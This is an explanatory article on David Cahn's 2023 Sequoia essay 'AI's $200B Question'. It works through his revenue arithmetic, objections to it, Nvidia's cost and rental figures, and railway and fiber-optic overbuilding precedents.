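# David Cahn's "AI's $200B Question" (Sequoia Capital, September 2023)

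## What did the essay argue, and how did it reach $200 billion?

*AI's $200B Question* is an essay of about 900 words that David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published in September 2023. Companies were then buying graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most AI models, from Nvidia, the main supplier, as fast as they could get them. Cahn argued that these companies were building more capacity than their customers had yet shown a need for. He estimated that users of AI products would have to spend $200 billion to pay back a single year's GPU purchases. Even with generous assumptions about what the large technology companies would earn from AI, he found a shortfall of more than $125 billion.

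Cahn's central question, about the "customer's customer", was how much end-customer revenue there was, which is what the final users of AI products pay. Nvidia often sells its chips to a cloud provider, a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that owns data centers and rents out computing. The cloud provider rents the chips to a business that builds something with AI, and that business needs paying customers of its own. Payments along this chain can grow for a while on investors' money, but in the long run they depend on end-customer revenue.

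Cahn confirmed that the essay was published in September 2023 in his June 2024 sequel, Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*. Chang Jiashuai of the outlet Hard AI gives the exact date as September 20 in a Chinese press report that reprints a condensed translation.

### Cahn, Sequoia and Nvidia's results

Sequoia, founded in 1972 and based in Menlo Park, California, buys stakes in private companies. It backs some when they are little more than an idea and others at the "growth" stage, when they already have products and sales. It invested in Apple and Cisco, and in 1993 it backed Nvidia, according to Fortune (2024).

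When Cahn warned about overbuilding, he was new to Sequoia and had already staked much of his short career on AI. Axios (2023) reported on February 1 that he was leaving the investment firm Coatue after five years to join Sequoia's growth team. He was 27, with degrees in finance and computer science, and Axios took the hire as a sign that the top venture firms wanted more expertise in AI and data. On Sequoia Capital's page *David Cahn*, he lists investments he led at Coatue in the AI companies Runway and Hugging Face, and recalls that many investors thought the AI market was too small when he started.

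Nvidia's earnings prompted the essay. On August 23, 2023, Nvidia (2023) reported revenue of $13.51 billion for the quarter that ended on July 30, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $10.32 billion of it, up 171% from a year earlier and 141% from the previous quarter. Cahn wrote that these results, coming after popular products such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, gave founders and investors hard evidence that AI could produce billions of dollars of new revenue. Investors were pouring money into AI at record valuations.

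Nvidia's new revenue was capital expenditure (CapEx) for its customers, meaning money spent on long-lived assets, in this case chips, buildings and power equipment. Cahn noted that Google, Microsoft and Meta had reported higher spending on data centers, and that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were reportedly large Nvidia customers. He expected Amazon, Oracle, Apple, Tesla and CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, to add to the total. This spending did not show whether end customers would pay for AI products.

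### From $50 billion to $200 billion

The calculation begins with Nvidia's GPU sales, which Cahn assumed would reach a run rate of $50 billion a year by the end of 2023. Run-rate revenue is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so $12.5 billion in one quarter is a run rate of $50 billion. Cahn called the $50 billion figure conservative and said it was based on analysts' forecasts.

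Nvidia's own figures support Cahn. Its data-center revenue in the July quarter was equivalent to about $41 billion a year. The company's results release, *NVIDIA Announces Record Financial Results for Q2 of 2023*, reposted by AleksandarK (2023), forecast total revenue of $16 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the next quarter. Gaming cards, workstation graphics, car chips and other products had brought in about $3.2 billion in the July quarter. If that stayed level, data-center revenue would reach about $12.8 billion in the quarter ending in October, a run rate of $51 billion. Data-center revenue includes some networking equipment, so revenue from GPUs alone was a little lower.

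The $50 billion was a forecast annual pace of GPU sales, and Nvidia had not yet sold that much in a year. Three years later, however, Fernholz described it in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?* as Nvidia's reported annual GPU revenue.

Cahn then doubled the $50 billion of GPU sales to $100 billion of data-center spending to account for running the chips. He wrote that for every dollar a company spends on a GPU, it spends roughly another dollar on "energy costs" in the data center.

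The word "energy" is inaccurate if taken literally. In the sequel, Cahn explained that he had used it as shorthand for everything other than the chips, including buildings, backup generators and power. He had in mind the total cost of ownership, which is the cost to buy, house, power and run equipment over its life. He estimated that GPUs make up half of that total, a share that some readers disputed. The shorthand also makes the timing unclear, because Cahn described the $200 billion as the revenue needed to pay back an upfront investment, but a data center's owner pays for electricity month by month, over years.

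Cahn next added a margin for the companies that use the GPUs, such as Starbucks, Tesla, GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant) or any new startup. He assumed that each would need to earn 50%, and the sequel makes clear that he meant gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product. Computing is the only direct cost in this calculation, so a business with a 50% gross margin spends half its revenue on computing, and its revenue has to be twice its computing bill. (A 50% markup on the bill would give only $150 billion.) The other half of its revenue is not all profit, since it also has to cover salaries, research and marketing.

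The whole calculation fits on one line:

**required revenue = run-rate GPU sales × 2 × 2 = $50 billion × 4 = $200 billion**

The assumptions are easier to see in a longer form:

**required revenue = GPU sales ÷ (GPU share of total cost × (1 − gross margin))**

With both shares at one half, the divisor is 0.25, so dividing by it multiplies the sales by four. Small changes to the inputs affect the result considerably. Raising only the gross margin, to 60%, increases the required revenue from $200 billion to $250 billion.

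Cahn deliberately left any profit for the cloud providers out of the $200 billion, and said that the total would have to be higher for them to earn a positive return. In effect, he had them charge $100 billion for computing that costs them $100 billion to provide. If they kept 20 cents of each dollar of rent as profit, their customers would pay $125 billion for the same computing, and the required revenue would rise to $250 billion.

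### The revenue tally

Cahn compared the $200 billion with a list of what companies might earn from AI. The list appeared in running text, and he did not give a total.

| Company | AI revenue | Basis in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Press report |
| Microsoft | $10 billion | The company's own expectation, as Cahn relayed it |
| Google | $10 billion | Assumed to be similar to Microsoft |
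| Meta, Apple | $10 billion each | Assumed |
| Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X, Tesla | $5 billion each | Placeholder |
| **Total** | **$71 billion** | |

Subtracting $71 billion from $200 billion leaves a revenue gap of $129 billion, which Cahn called a "$125B+ hole". Chang's report rounds the tally to $75 billion, which makes the gap exactly $125 billion, and that version has been widely repeated. The original wording is ambiguous about the last six companies, since "a $5B placeholder" could mean $5 billion for each or for the whole group. In the sequel, Cahn specified $5 billion for each. The other reading would cut the tally to $46 billion and widen the gap to $154 billion, well above the number he published.

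Very little of the $71 billion was known revenue. The OpenAI figure came from a report by the technology news site The Information, apparently *OpenAI Passes $1 Billion Revenue Pace as Big Companies Boost AI Spending*, and reflected a pace rather than a completed year. Taylor (2023), summarizing the report for Fortune on August 30, wrote that OpenAI was on track for more than $1 billion in annual revenue, or about $80 million a month. Microsoft hoped to earn its $10 billion from products such as its Copilot assistants, but Cahn did not say by when. Cahn made up the remaining $60 billion, 85% of the total, for the sake of argument. He called the figures "dummy assumptions" and stressed that a large gap remained even if one assumed extremely generous gains.

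Cahn credited the big companies with tens of billions of dollars that they had not earned, and the total still fell far short. Many people later quoted his tally as a measurement, which is odd because it was closer to a generous assumption.

Cahn was less generous in choosing which companies to count. The essay names Amazon among the expected buyers of GPUs, but the tally omits it, along with every startup except OpenAI. Giving Amazon the same $10 billion as Google would have reduced the gap to $119 billion. The Oracle entry may be too generous, because Oracle rents out computing, and part of its AI revenue would be rent from other companies in the chain rather than revenue from end customers. The placeholders are so rough that neither point matters much, but together they are a reason not to rely on the difference between $125 billion and $129 billion.

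### Lifetime revenue and annual revenue

A larger problem is that the essay subtracts annual revenue from lifetime revenue. The $200 billion is all the revenue earned with one year's chips over the years they are in use, and Cahn used the word "lifetime" in the essay. The tally subtracted from it is annual. OpenAI's $1 billion was a yearly pace, and in the sequel Cahn described the $10 billion entries as annual revenue.

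Readers almost immediately overlooked that the $200 billion was lifetime revenue, which is easy to miss because the essay uses the word "lifetime" only once. Chang's translation omits it and says the AI industry needs $200 billion in revenue and is currently $125 billion short. The newsletter Ben's Bites, in *a16z investor*, compared $200 billion of required "AI revenue" with the $75 billion "available". That comparison ignores the difference in time period and treats Cahn's assumptions as existing income.

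An example shows when the subtraction is legitimate. Suppose companies buy $50 billion of GPUs every year, and each year's chips start work at the beginning of that year and earn evenly over a four-year life. The essay gives no lifespan, but four years fits the sequel, where Cahn discussed how much value Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip in 2023, would hold after three to four years. Under these assumptions, each year's batch of chips must earn $200 billion over its life, or $50 billion a year.

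| Year | Chips in use | Revenue needed that year | Cahn's tally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One year's purchases | $50 billion | $71 billion | $21 billion over |
| 2 | Two years' purchases | $100 billion | $71 billion | $29 billion short |
| 3 | Three years' purchases | $150 billion | $71 billion | $79 billion short |
| 4 onward | Four years' purchases | $200 billion | $71 billion | $129 billion short |

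In year five the oldest chips drop out as new ones arrive, so the need stays at $200 billion a year. The gap that Cahn published therefore applies once companies have kept buying at the 2023 pace for as long as a chip lasts. His wording allows for this, because he wrote of a hole to fill "for each year of CapEx at today's levels". In the first year, the revenue in the tally would have been more than enough. It would also have been enough if companies had bought GPUs for one year and then stopped, since $71 billion a year for four years comes to $284 billion, more than the $200 billion required.

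The chips' lifespan affects how soon the gap reaches its full size, but not how large it gets. If chips lasted six years instead of four, each would need to generate less revenue per year, but more of them would be running at once. The total revenue needed each year would still level off at $200 billion, but in year six instead of year four.

Assuming that a GPU earns the same amount every year is generous, however. Newer chips tend to push down the price of renting older ones, so a GPU probably earns most when it is new. If each year's purchases earned 40% of their lifetime revenue in the first year, then 30%, 20% and 10%, the revenue needed would already exceed the tally in year one, at $80 billion, and would rise to $140 billion in year two and $180 billion in year three.

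If purchases instead doubled every year, the chips bought in year four would need to earn $1.6 trillion over their lifetime. The revenue needed during that year would be $750 billion, again assuming that chips earn evenly over their lifetime. Comparing the $1.6 trillion with one year's sales would therefore overstate the shortfall by $850 billion. The difference between lifetime and annual revenue became more important as Cahn repeated the exercise with larger numbers, up to $1.5 trillion in *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026).

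This doesn't solve the problem for the companies that were buying GPUs in 2023. The $71 billion was mostly hypothetical, and the only reported AI revenue in the essay was OpenAI's $1 billion, far below even the $50 billion needed in year one. But read correctly, the essay implies that the industry had several years to close the gap, which is a milder criticism than saying it was already $125 billion short.

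### A glut that would help founders

Cahn opened the Sequoia Capital essay with his conclusion that companies were building too much GPU capacity, which would be good in the long term but could get "messy" in the short term. This conclusion is a forecast, because his arithmetic gives only the amount of revenue needed, and whether companies have overbuilt depends on how much revenue arrives and how soon. Cahn acknowledged this midway through the essay, where he defined the $200 billion question as how much of the spending was due to real end-customer demand and how much was in anticipation of it.

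Cahn was optimistic about the long term because he expected the cost of running AI to fall once the GPU shortage gave way to a surplus. Many AI startups were spending much of the money they had raised on GPUs, and he thought lower costs would let existing companies develop more products and draw more founders into the field. He compared this with the arrival of cloud computing, which let software companies start building without first buying racks of servers. He added that overbuilding in past technology cycles had often destroyed investors' capital while making later innovation cheaper.

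Cahn therefore advised startups to stop concentrating on infrastructure. Data centers were going up, many companies were developing foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products), and the programming tools were already "pretty good". But the field lacked products that people would use every day and pay for. By the last paragraphs, he had changed the $200 billion question from how much demand there was to what founders were going to do with all this computing.

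Cahn also presented the gap as an opening for startups. He wrote that Sequoia aimed to "follow the GPUs" to the companies creating value for end customers, and that it wanted to invest in them. The essay ends by inviting founders to get in touch and giving Cahn's email address.

Sequoia had several interests in the argument. Cheap computing would help the young software companies it funds. It also had ties to OpenAI, the largest AI startup of the time. On Sequoia's page *Sonya Huang*, another partner recalls meeting the OpenAI team more than a year before ChatGPT's launch and describes working with the company at Sequoia. A venture firm looking for founders also has good reason to describe $125 billion in missing revenue as an opportunity, whereas a reader who owned shares in a company buying the GPUs could have taken it as a warning to sell.

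## How did investors and analysts first respond, and which objections hold?

The fullest known reply to Cahn came from Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the rival venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a Twitter thread that Ben's Bites summarized. Appenzeller argued that electricity costs far less than Cahn had assumed, that the return on GPUs would appear as revenue from other products, and that $50 billion is small compared with global IT spending. He was right about electricity, but other data center costs offset most of his correction. The comparison with IT spending is weak, but his point about other products is more serious because it challenges how Cahn counted AI revenue.

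Appenzeller knows data centers well and has a stake in them. Andreessen Horowitz's *Guido Appenzeller* page lists AI, infrastructure and silicon among his investment areas, and lists him as a former chief technology officer of Intel's data platforms group. An investor in AI infrastructure has an incentive to reject the claim that there is too much of it. Cahn's firm also had an interest, since it stood to gain from cheap computing.

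According to the newsletter, Appenzeller also accused Cahn of confusing different financial metrics. The newsletter gives no example, but the accusation would fit Cahn's subtraction of one year's revenue from lifetime revenue.

### Electricity and the rest of the data center

Appenzeller estimated that each dollar of hardware needs about $0.15 of electricity over five years, whereas Cahn had put "energy costs" at roughly a dollar.

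Nvidia's prices support Appenzeller's claim. Nvidia's *Investor Presentation* (2023), published that October, lists two servers with a total of 16 H100 GPUs at $400,000, or $25,000 per GPU. Fifteen percent of that is $3,750, which at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour buys enough electricity to run a 1.2-kilowatt device continuously for five years. Nvidia rates the H100 with the highest power draw at 700 watts, which leaves about 500 watts for cooling and the rest of the server. For electricity to cost as much as the hardware, each GPU would have to draw about 8 kilowatts continuously over the same five years. The venture investor Tunguz (2024) put the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server at $400,000 to $450,000, about twice as much per GPU. At that price, electricity would be an even smaller share of the hardware cost.

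If electricity were the only cost besides the chips, $50 billion of GPUs would cost $57.5 billion to own and run. To earn a 50% gross margin, the customers would need $115 billion in revenue. The revenue gap would shrink from $129 billion to $44 billion.

But electricity is only one of the costs that Cahn grouped under "energy". In a footnote to his June 2024 Sequoia Capital sequel, he defended the one-half share by saying that Nvidia had come to "the exact same metric", citing page 14 of the company's October 2023 presentation, which came out a few days after his original essay.

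Page 14 is a slide about the profits from renting out GPUs. Nvidia put the four-year cost of a data center with 16,000 GPUs at about $1 billion, divided into GPU computing, networking, and building and operating the facility. It put the rent over the same period at about $2.5 billion, at $4 per GPU per hour. The slide gives no figure for any of the three parts of the cost, so readers cannot use it to derive Cahn's figure of one half for the GPU share.

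A month later, Nvidia's *Investor Presentation Q3 FY24* (2023), dated November 27, included the missing figure. According to an extra line on the same slide, $1 spent on Nvidia "compute and networking" can bring a cloud provider $5 of revenue over four years. If $2.5 billion is five times the amount spent with Nvidia, then $0.5 billion, half of the total cost, goes to Nvidia.

So Cahn was right that GPUs make up half the cost, provided that this half includes networking. GPU servers alone make up 40%, since 16,000 GPUs at the October presentation's $25,000 each cost $400 million of the $1 billion. If the $50 billion in Cahn's essay includes networking, as Nvidia's data-center revenue does, the required revenue stays at $200 billion. If it covers only GPU servers, the required revenue rises to $250 billion.

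Buildings outlast chips, which is a better objection to the one-half share than the price of electricity. In *Does AI datacenter capex make financial sense?*, a rough estimate, the investor Balancier Capital assumed $113 billion of GPUs in facilities costing $274 billion altogether. The GPUs are only 41% of the upfront spending. But Balancier gave the GPUs a life of five years and everything else a life of 20, so the next three generations of chips can use the same buildings. Over the first GPUs' five years, the other assets lose about $40 billion of their value, or 36 cents for each dollar of GPUs.

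Adding Appenzeller's 15 cents of electricity brings the extra cost to 51 cents per dollar, and the required revenue to about $151 billion. That figure is probably too low, because Balancier put networking gear in the 20-year group, although it ages much faster than a building, and the calculation leaves out staff and the return investors expect on a 20-year investment. Still, it shows that Cahn's doubling is on the high side if the revenue from one batch of chips has to cover only that batch's share of the building's cost.

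More recent figures also suggest that buying equipment costs far more than running it. The Bernstein analyst Rasgon (2026) found that depreciation was the dominant operating cost of an AI data center, at about $7.2 billion a year in the case he worked through, and that personnel costs were negligible.

### What happens when cloud providers make a profit

Cahn used one half of Nvidia's slide to defend his cost estimate. The other half, on rent, implies that his $200 billion was much too low.

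Cahn had left out any profit for cloud providers, and the higher that profit is, the more end customers have to spend. Nvidia was telling those providers how much they could make by renting out its chips. Rent of $2.5 billion on costs of $1 billion would leave them 60% of their revenue as profit. At five dollars of rent per dollar of Nvidia equipment, $50 billion of equipment would bring in $250 billion. The businesses paying that rent need their own 50% gross margin, so end customers would have to spend $500 billion.

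However, Nvidia's rental figure is too high even on its own assumptions. If customers rented all 16,000 GPUs at $4 for every hour of the four years, they would pay $2.24 billion. If they rented the chips 80% of the time, which is still a high rate, they would pay about $1.8 billion, and the required revenue would fall to about $360 billion. Nvidia labeled the November version of the slide illustrative, and it is best read as a sales pitch.

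Nvidia later made a bigger claim. In a passage that Tunguz quoted in May 2024, the company said that a business selling access to Meta's Llama 3 model could earn $7 over four years for each dollar it spent on servers with the newer H200 chip. This estimate assumes that "current prices per token" would hold for all four years (a token is a small chunk of text, the unit by which such businesses charge). But Nvidia itself was promising much faster chips, which could lower those prices.

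The table shows how much these choices change the result. Every row starts from $50 billion of purchases and a 50% gross margin for the companies using the GPUs, and the last column subtracts the same $71 billion of assumed AI revenue.

| Assumption | Required revenue | Revenue gap |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity is the only added cost | $115 billion | $44 billion |
| Electricity, plus five years' wear on assets that last 20 | $151 billion | $80 billion |
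| As Cahn published it | $200 billion | $129 billion |
| GPU servers are 40% of total cost | $250 billion | $179 billion |
| Cloud providers charge $4 an hour, with 80% of hours rented | $360 billion | $289 billion |
| Cloud providers earn what Nvidia projected | $500 billion | $429 billion |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, so $200 billion is at best a rough guide. But there is a gap in every row, and the two largest changes both come from allowing the cloud providers a profit. Anyone who argues that correcting Cahn's costs would eliminate the gap has to assume that these companies will keep renting out computing at cost.

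### Revenue inside other products

In his argument about other products, Appenzeller disputes the $71 billion rather than the required revenue. His example is networking equipment. Companies spend more than $200 billion a year on it, he said, and multiplying by four, as Cahn did with GPUs, would mean that the world needs $800 billion of "networking software" revenue. No such revenue exists, yet nobody concludes that companies have bought too many routers. Google, for example, uses its network to sell advertising, so the return appears in its accounts as advertising revenue.

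This is a good argument, and Cahn's essay has a weakness that makes it better. Among the end users who would have to earn a margin on their GPUs, Cahn listed Starbucks. If Starbucks rents GPUs to plan its staffing, the return will appear as coffee sales or a lower wage bill, and no one will record it as AI revenue. Cahn's requirement therefore covers companies whose returns his tally would miss. The tally is mostly about AI products, such as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard. (The $10 billion each for Meta and Apple might include some advertising or phone sales, since Cahn named no products for them.)

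Some of the GPUs in the $50 billion were certainly for existing businesses. Nvidia attributed its data-center sales in the quarter to October 2023 to large language models, generative AI applications and recommendation engines, which choose the posts, products and ads a person sees. A company that buys GPUs for its recommendation engine already has paying customers. Nvidia did not say how much of the demand came from recommendation engines.

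Nvidia put digital advertising at $700 billion a year. If hidden revenue from that source alone were to fill the $129 billion gap, AI would have to raise the total 18% above what it would otherwise have been. But the true figure could be about half that, because Google and Meta don't need a 50% gross margin on the extra revenue. They already have their salespeople, and a better-aimed ad adds little to their other costs. Half of the $71 billion in the tally would pay for $35.5 billion of the $100 billion of computing, and the rest would take $64.5 billion of extra revenue that is almost all profit, or 9% of digital advertising. Savings work the same way, since a company that cuts its costs by a dollar keeps the whole dollar.

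Nine percent is a lot but not absurd. However, the extra money would have to be new to the industry. If Meta's better targeting only takes advertisers from Google, Meta recovers its spending on GPUs but Google does not.

Outsiders can hardly test any of this. Google or Meta can show one random group of users the ads that a new model chose, show another group the old model's choices, and compare the revenue, but they rarely publish the results. An outsider sees only total advertising revenue, which also depends on the economy, on prices and on how many people use the service. A believer can therefore credit AI with any growth and say that a weak year would have been worse without it.

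Profits provide a slower test. Any returns must eventually reach somebody's profits, so the companies buying and renting GPUs should, taken together, earn more on their capital as the spending grows. If their profits rise no faster than depreciation, it will be hard to keep saying that the revenue is merely hidden. This test can't settle the question for 2023, when most of the chips had barely been used. Appenzeller's argument shows that a low count of AI product sales doesn't prove overbuilding, but it doesn't show that the missing returns exist.

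### A share of the world's IT budget

Appenzeller expected AI to become part of every product that contains software, so he thought companies could easily spread $50 billion of GPUs over $5 trillion of worldwide IT spending. The GPUs are 1% of that total, and even Cahn's $200 billion is only 4%.

The percentages are a useful answer to anyone who thinks the world couldn't pay $200 billion, but they don't show whether it will want to. Fifty billion dollars of equipment would be 1% of $5 trillion even if the equipment were useless. Companies will add 4% to their IT budgets only if AI earns or saves them more than that, and whether it will is the question in dispute.

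The $5 trillion also includes a lot that GPUs cannot replace. Spending on servers is a narrower comparison, and it totaled $140 billion in 2023, according to Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024). Nvidia's $50 billion pace is more than a third of that, though the comparison is loose because the server figure is a year's spending and Nvidia's is an end-of-year run rate. Gartner found that spending on servers rose 9.5% while the number shipped fell 14.5%, so the average server cost about 28% more than the year before. It said demand for AI servers influenced the rise in spending, and it expected ordinary companies to keep holding back on server purchases in 2024.

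A few very large buyers were bearing much of the cost, which had not yet been spread across everyone's IT budget. In the sequel, Cahn noted that the big cloud providers accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-center revenue in its fourth quarter, and he estimated Microsoft's share alone at 22%. For the cost to be spread as Appenzeller described, these companies would first have to pass it on to millions of customers.

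Appenzeller's main complaint, which underlay his objections to the arithmetic, was that Cahn underestimated how much AI would change. That is hard to reconcile with the long-term optimism in Cahn's original essay. In a later Sequoia essay, *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, Cahn called the investments part of "the critical path" to AI's long-term impact, whether or not they made a profit before the equipment lost its value. An investor can believe that AI will transform every industry and still think that chips bought in 2023 will be obsolete before that happens.

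### Two venture firms and the press

The Information reported in *Sequoia, Andreessen at Odds Over Chip Shortage* that Andreessen Horowitz was stockpiling GPUs and renting them to startups, which suggested that the firm did not expect the shortage to ease soon. The article said that Sequoia, by contrast, thought the shortage had already peaked and that rising production would lose investors money, though this view is plainly Cahn's.

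The two firms' investments fit their positions. According to The Information, Andreessen Horowitz had led 19 generative AI deals over two years, worth an estimated $1.3 billion, or about $68 million each. It had also backed Mistral and xAI, which need enormous numbers of GPUs to train large models. Sequoia had led roughly two dozen deals worth $400 million, or about $17 million each, mostly in young companies such as the legal AI startup Harvey. Cheaper computing helps companies like Harvey but reduces the value of GPUs that a firm holds to rent out, though the firm may have bought them mainly to win deals with founders who couldn't get chips elsewhere.

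Public doubts about AI profits predate Cahn's essay. Two months earlier, on July 13, 2023, Confino's *Don’t bet on the A.I. boom leading to massive profits* (2023) reported a warning by Dhaval Joshi, a strategist at BCA Research, who pointed to the technology bubble of the 1990s. DP Tribune's *‘Unprecedented’ AI server buildout may be happening too quickly, this analyst warns* (2023) appeared on October 17, four weeks after the essay. The analyst said that forecasts for server growth exceeded anything seen during the rise of the internet, and that the long-term outlook was positive but the risk of overbuilding was high. This is very close to Cahn's position, but the notice does not mention him, and the analyst may well have reached it independently.

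The Chinese press responded to Cahn directly. Chang introduced a condensed translation of Cahn's article by observing that most technology companies were still losing money on AI products to gain publicity, and that it was hard to say whether consumers would pay. The report did not question Cahn's figures.

Cahn's argument drew wider coverage in June 2024, when his sequel raised the required revenue to $600 billion. Constellation Research's *The generative AI buildout, overcapacity and what history tells us* discussed the new figure and noted that Cahn had first raised the issue in September 2023. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year* wrongly presented a lifetime total as an annual one, and this error mattered more now that the pace of purchases had tripled in nine months.

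Cahn wrote in the sequel that the GPU shortage had almost entirely gone, judging by the people he spoke to, most of whom could get GPUs fairly easily. He expected another shortage when Nvidia's next chip, the B100, arrived. Andreessen Horowitz has since moved toward his forecast of a glut. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen expected the chip shortage to end in overcapacity, which would benefit companies that build AI applications, according to Wallstreetcn's *Shortages will eventually lead to surpluses* (January 2026). Cahn had predicted much the same in 2023, but Andreessen was still talking about a shortage more than two years later.

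## Who would lose money if too much were built?

Cahn expected the owners of the chips to lose money and the people who use them to gain, though he only implied this in the original essay. His one sentence on past technology cycles said that overbuilding had "often incinerated capital", but he named no railroad or telecom company and did not say who had lost the money. However, the buyers he listed were mostly large technology companies. A cloud provider that bought GPUs at full price and then had to rent them out cheaply would take a loss, especially since his $200 billion figure left it no profit to begin with, and its customers would get a bargain.

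History mostly supports Cahn about the losses. But GPUs bought in 2023 have held up better than he expected, and lenders now supply much of the money that technology companies used to provide from their own cash.

### The railroad objection

Critics told Cahn that buying GPUs was like building railroads, because once the tracks are there, the trains come, followed by farm exports and shopping malls. In the June 2024 Sequoia Capital sequel, Cahn agreed but said the comparison left out what happens to the people who pay for the tracks.

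Companies that rent out GPUs by the hour have much less pricing power than a company that owns the railroad tracks between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The railroad can charge high prices because only so many lines fit between two cities, but one company's H100 does the same work as another's, and new competitors kept arriving. Cahn expected competition to push rents down toward marginal cost (the cost of running a chip for one more hour), as often happens with airlines. At that price, the rent covers the owner's electricity bill but not the price of the chip.

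Chips also lose value faster than railroad tracks. Cahn wrote that Nvidia's upcoming B100 would perform 2.5 times as well as the H100 for 25% more money, or twice as well per dollar. If competition set the B100's rent just high enough to recover its purchase price, an H100's owner could charge only half of the rent needed to recover the H100's price.

Cahn concluded that a glut of GPUs would cause harm "primarily to investors". He cited a history of technology investing, *The Engines That Move Markets*, for the lesson that many people lose a lot of money in speculative waves. Many railroad investors, for example, lost heavily.

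In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, Cahn explained why some of the world's best-informed companies might build too much. If there were only one AI company in the world, he argued, it would take its time, wait for some revenue and improve each data center before starting the next. Microsoft, Amazon and Google cannot do that, because each has to match the others or risk its share of a cloud market that Cahn put at $250 billion. A company that expects to lose $10 billion on new data centers should still build them if it would otherwise lose $15 billion of profit as customers left for a rival with more GPUs. Cahn noted that only companies able to survive big write-offs can take such losses, and that for them overbuilding "may be perfectly rational". Since they carry much of the risk, he called the spending "effectively a subsidy" for startups.

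If he is right, a revenue gap doesn't prove that any one company has made a mistake. But the gap remains, because when three rivals all spend money to keep their customers and succeed, the industry has no more revenue than before.

### British railways in the 1840s

The mathematician Odlyzko (2010) called Britain's Railway Mania by many measures the greatest technology mania in history in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. Railway share prices doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845 and then fell sharply, according to the history page *Railway Mania*. Construction continued well after the fall, and in 1847 the railways employed about twice as many laborers as the British Army had soldiers. Odlyzko estimated that the total spending, as a share of the economy, was equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the United States today.

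Individual investors, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters, provided almost all of this money. Because they could pay for shares in installments, many committed to buying more than they could afford outright. Experience gave investors little protection. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found that the records included very few naive investors and that railway insiders, who invested substantial sums of their own, did no better than other experienced investors. This is a reason not to assume that Microsoft and Google must be right because they know the business.

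Odlyzko argued that investors had trustworthy figures showing that demand for the railways would be too low. Cahn attempted the same kind of check with much rougher figures.

The country kept the railways, and Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the mania benefited the British economy as a whole. But the 1840s mania was one of three, and the others ended differently, so the critics who brought up railroads could have found precedents for very different outcomes. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, showed that the mania of the 1830s, equivalent to about $2 trillion, was profitable for investors. The 1860s mania was a disaster for them, and Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, reports that Odlyzko considers it debatable whether the social gains outweighed the losses.

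Harford also quotes a complaint in the *Edinburgh Review* from the 1830s that two, three or four companies were often starting rival lines on the same route. Many promoters never built their lines, but the quotation suggests that Cahn exaggerated the pricing power of railroads. This helps his case, because if competition could ruin the owners of tracks that lasted for decades, it should be even more dangerous for the owners of chips.

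### American fiber-optic networks around 2000

In the late 1990s, American telecom companies laid long-distance fiber-optic cable because they expected enormous internet traffic. Many believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Research by Odlyzko, recounted in TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*, found that it was growing by 75% to 150% a year. Doubling every 100 days would have multiplied traffic by about 158 over two years, while the actual rates multiplied it by three to six.

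Odlyzko estimated the money wasted on long-haul fiber in the United States at about $100 billion. That was roughly 1% of US GDP in 2000, whereas he estimated British railway investment in the 1840s at 15% to 20% of GDP.

Telecom companies had borrowed heavily, so lenders lost money along with shareholders. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, written during the crash, put the industry's debt at $650 billion and its bond defaults so far that year at $14 billion. The Richmond Fed later explained that traffic rose, but carriers did not earn enough to cover their operating costs and repay the debt they had taken on to build their networks. The sector had more than 60 bankruptcies, according to Communications of the ACM, and the trouble spread to its equipment suppliers.

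Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that telecom companies were using only 5% of the fiber in the ground in mid-2001. That number makes the waste look worse than it was, because extra strands cost little once a trench is open. Companies laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the following decade, and some of the old fiber was still unused when growth resumed.

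Cahn wrote that physical infrastructure has no equivalent of the steady improvement in chips, but fiber is a counterexample. Hogendorn describes how the cost of sending a bit over fiber fell exponentially during the boom, largely because new equipment at the ends of a cable let one strand carry dozens of signals. This worsened the glut, but it also increased the capacity of existing fiber. Nobody can upgrade a 2023 GPU in the same way. Fiber could sit unused for ten years and still be useful, whereas an idle H100 will be close to worthless by 2033. The buildings and power connections around it may still be useful, so they are the part of an AI data center that fits the hopeful version of the railroad story.

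### What an H100 has earned

In Nvidia's example, a data center with 16,000 GPUs costs $1 billion, or roughly $1.78 per GPU for every hour of the four years. If customers pay for only 80% of those hours, the owner must charge about $2.23 per GPU-hour to break even.

Public data on what customers paid to rent H100s in 2023 is poor, but rents clearly fell over the next two years. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* describes them as dramatically lower by late 2025 than at the chip's 2023 launch, after Amazon cut its price by about 44% in June 2025. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, dates the low point for one-year contract prices to October 2025.

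Rents then rose. SemiAnalysis attributed this to demand for AI agents and open models, and to memory prices that made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned projects. The rise continued into September 2026, when the H100 rental rate on Ornn, a trading platform for computing, was up 22% in a month, according to 정's (2026) Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. By mid-October the signals were mixed, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a wide gap between advertised and actual prices.

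| Date | Rent per H100 per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $4.00 | Assumed in a sales presentation | Nvidia |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
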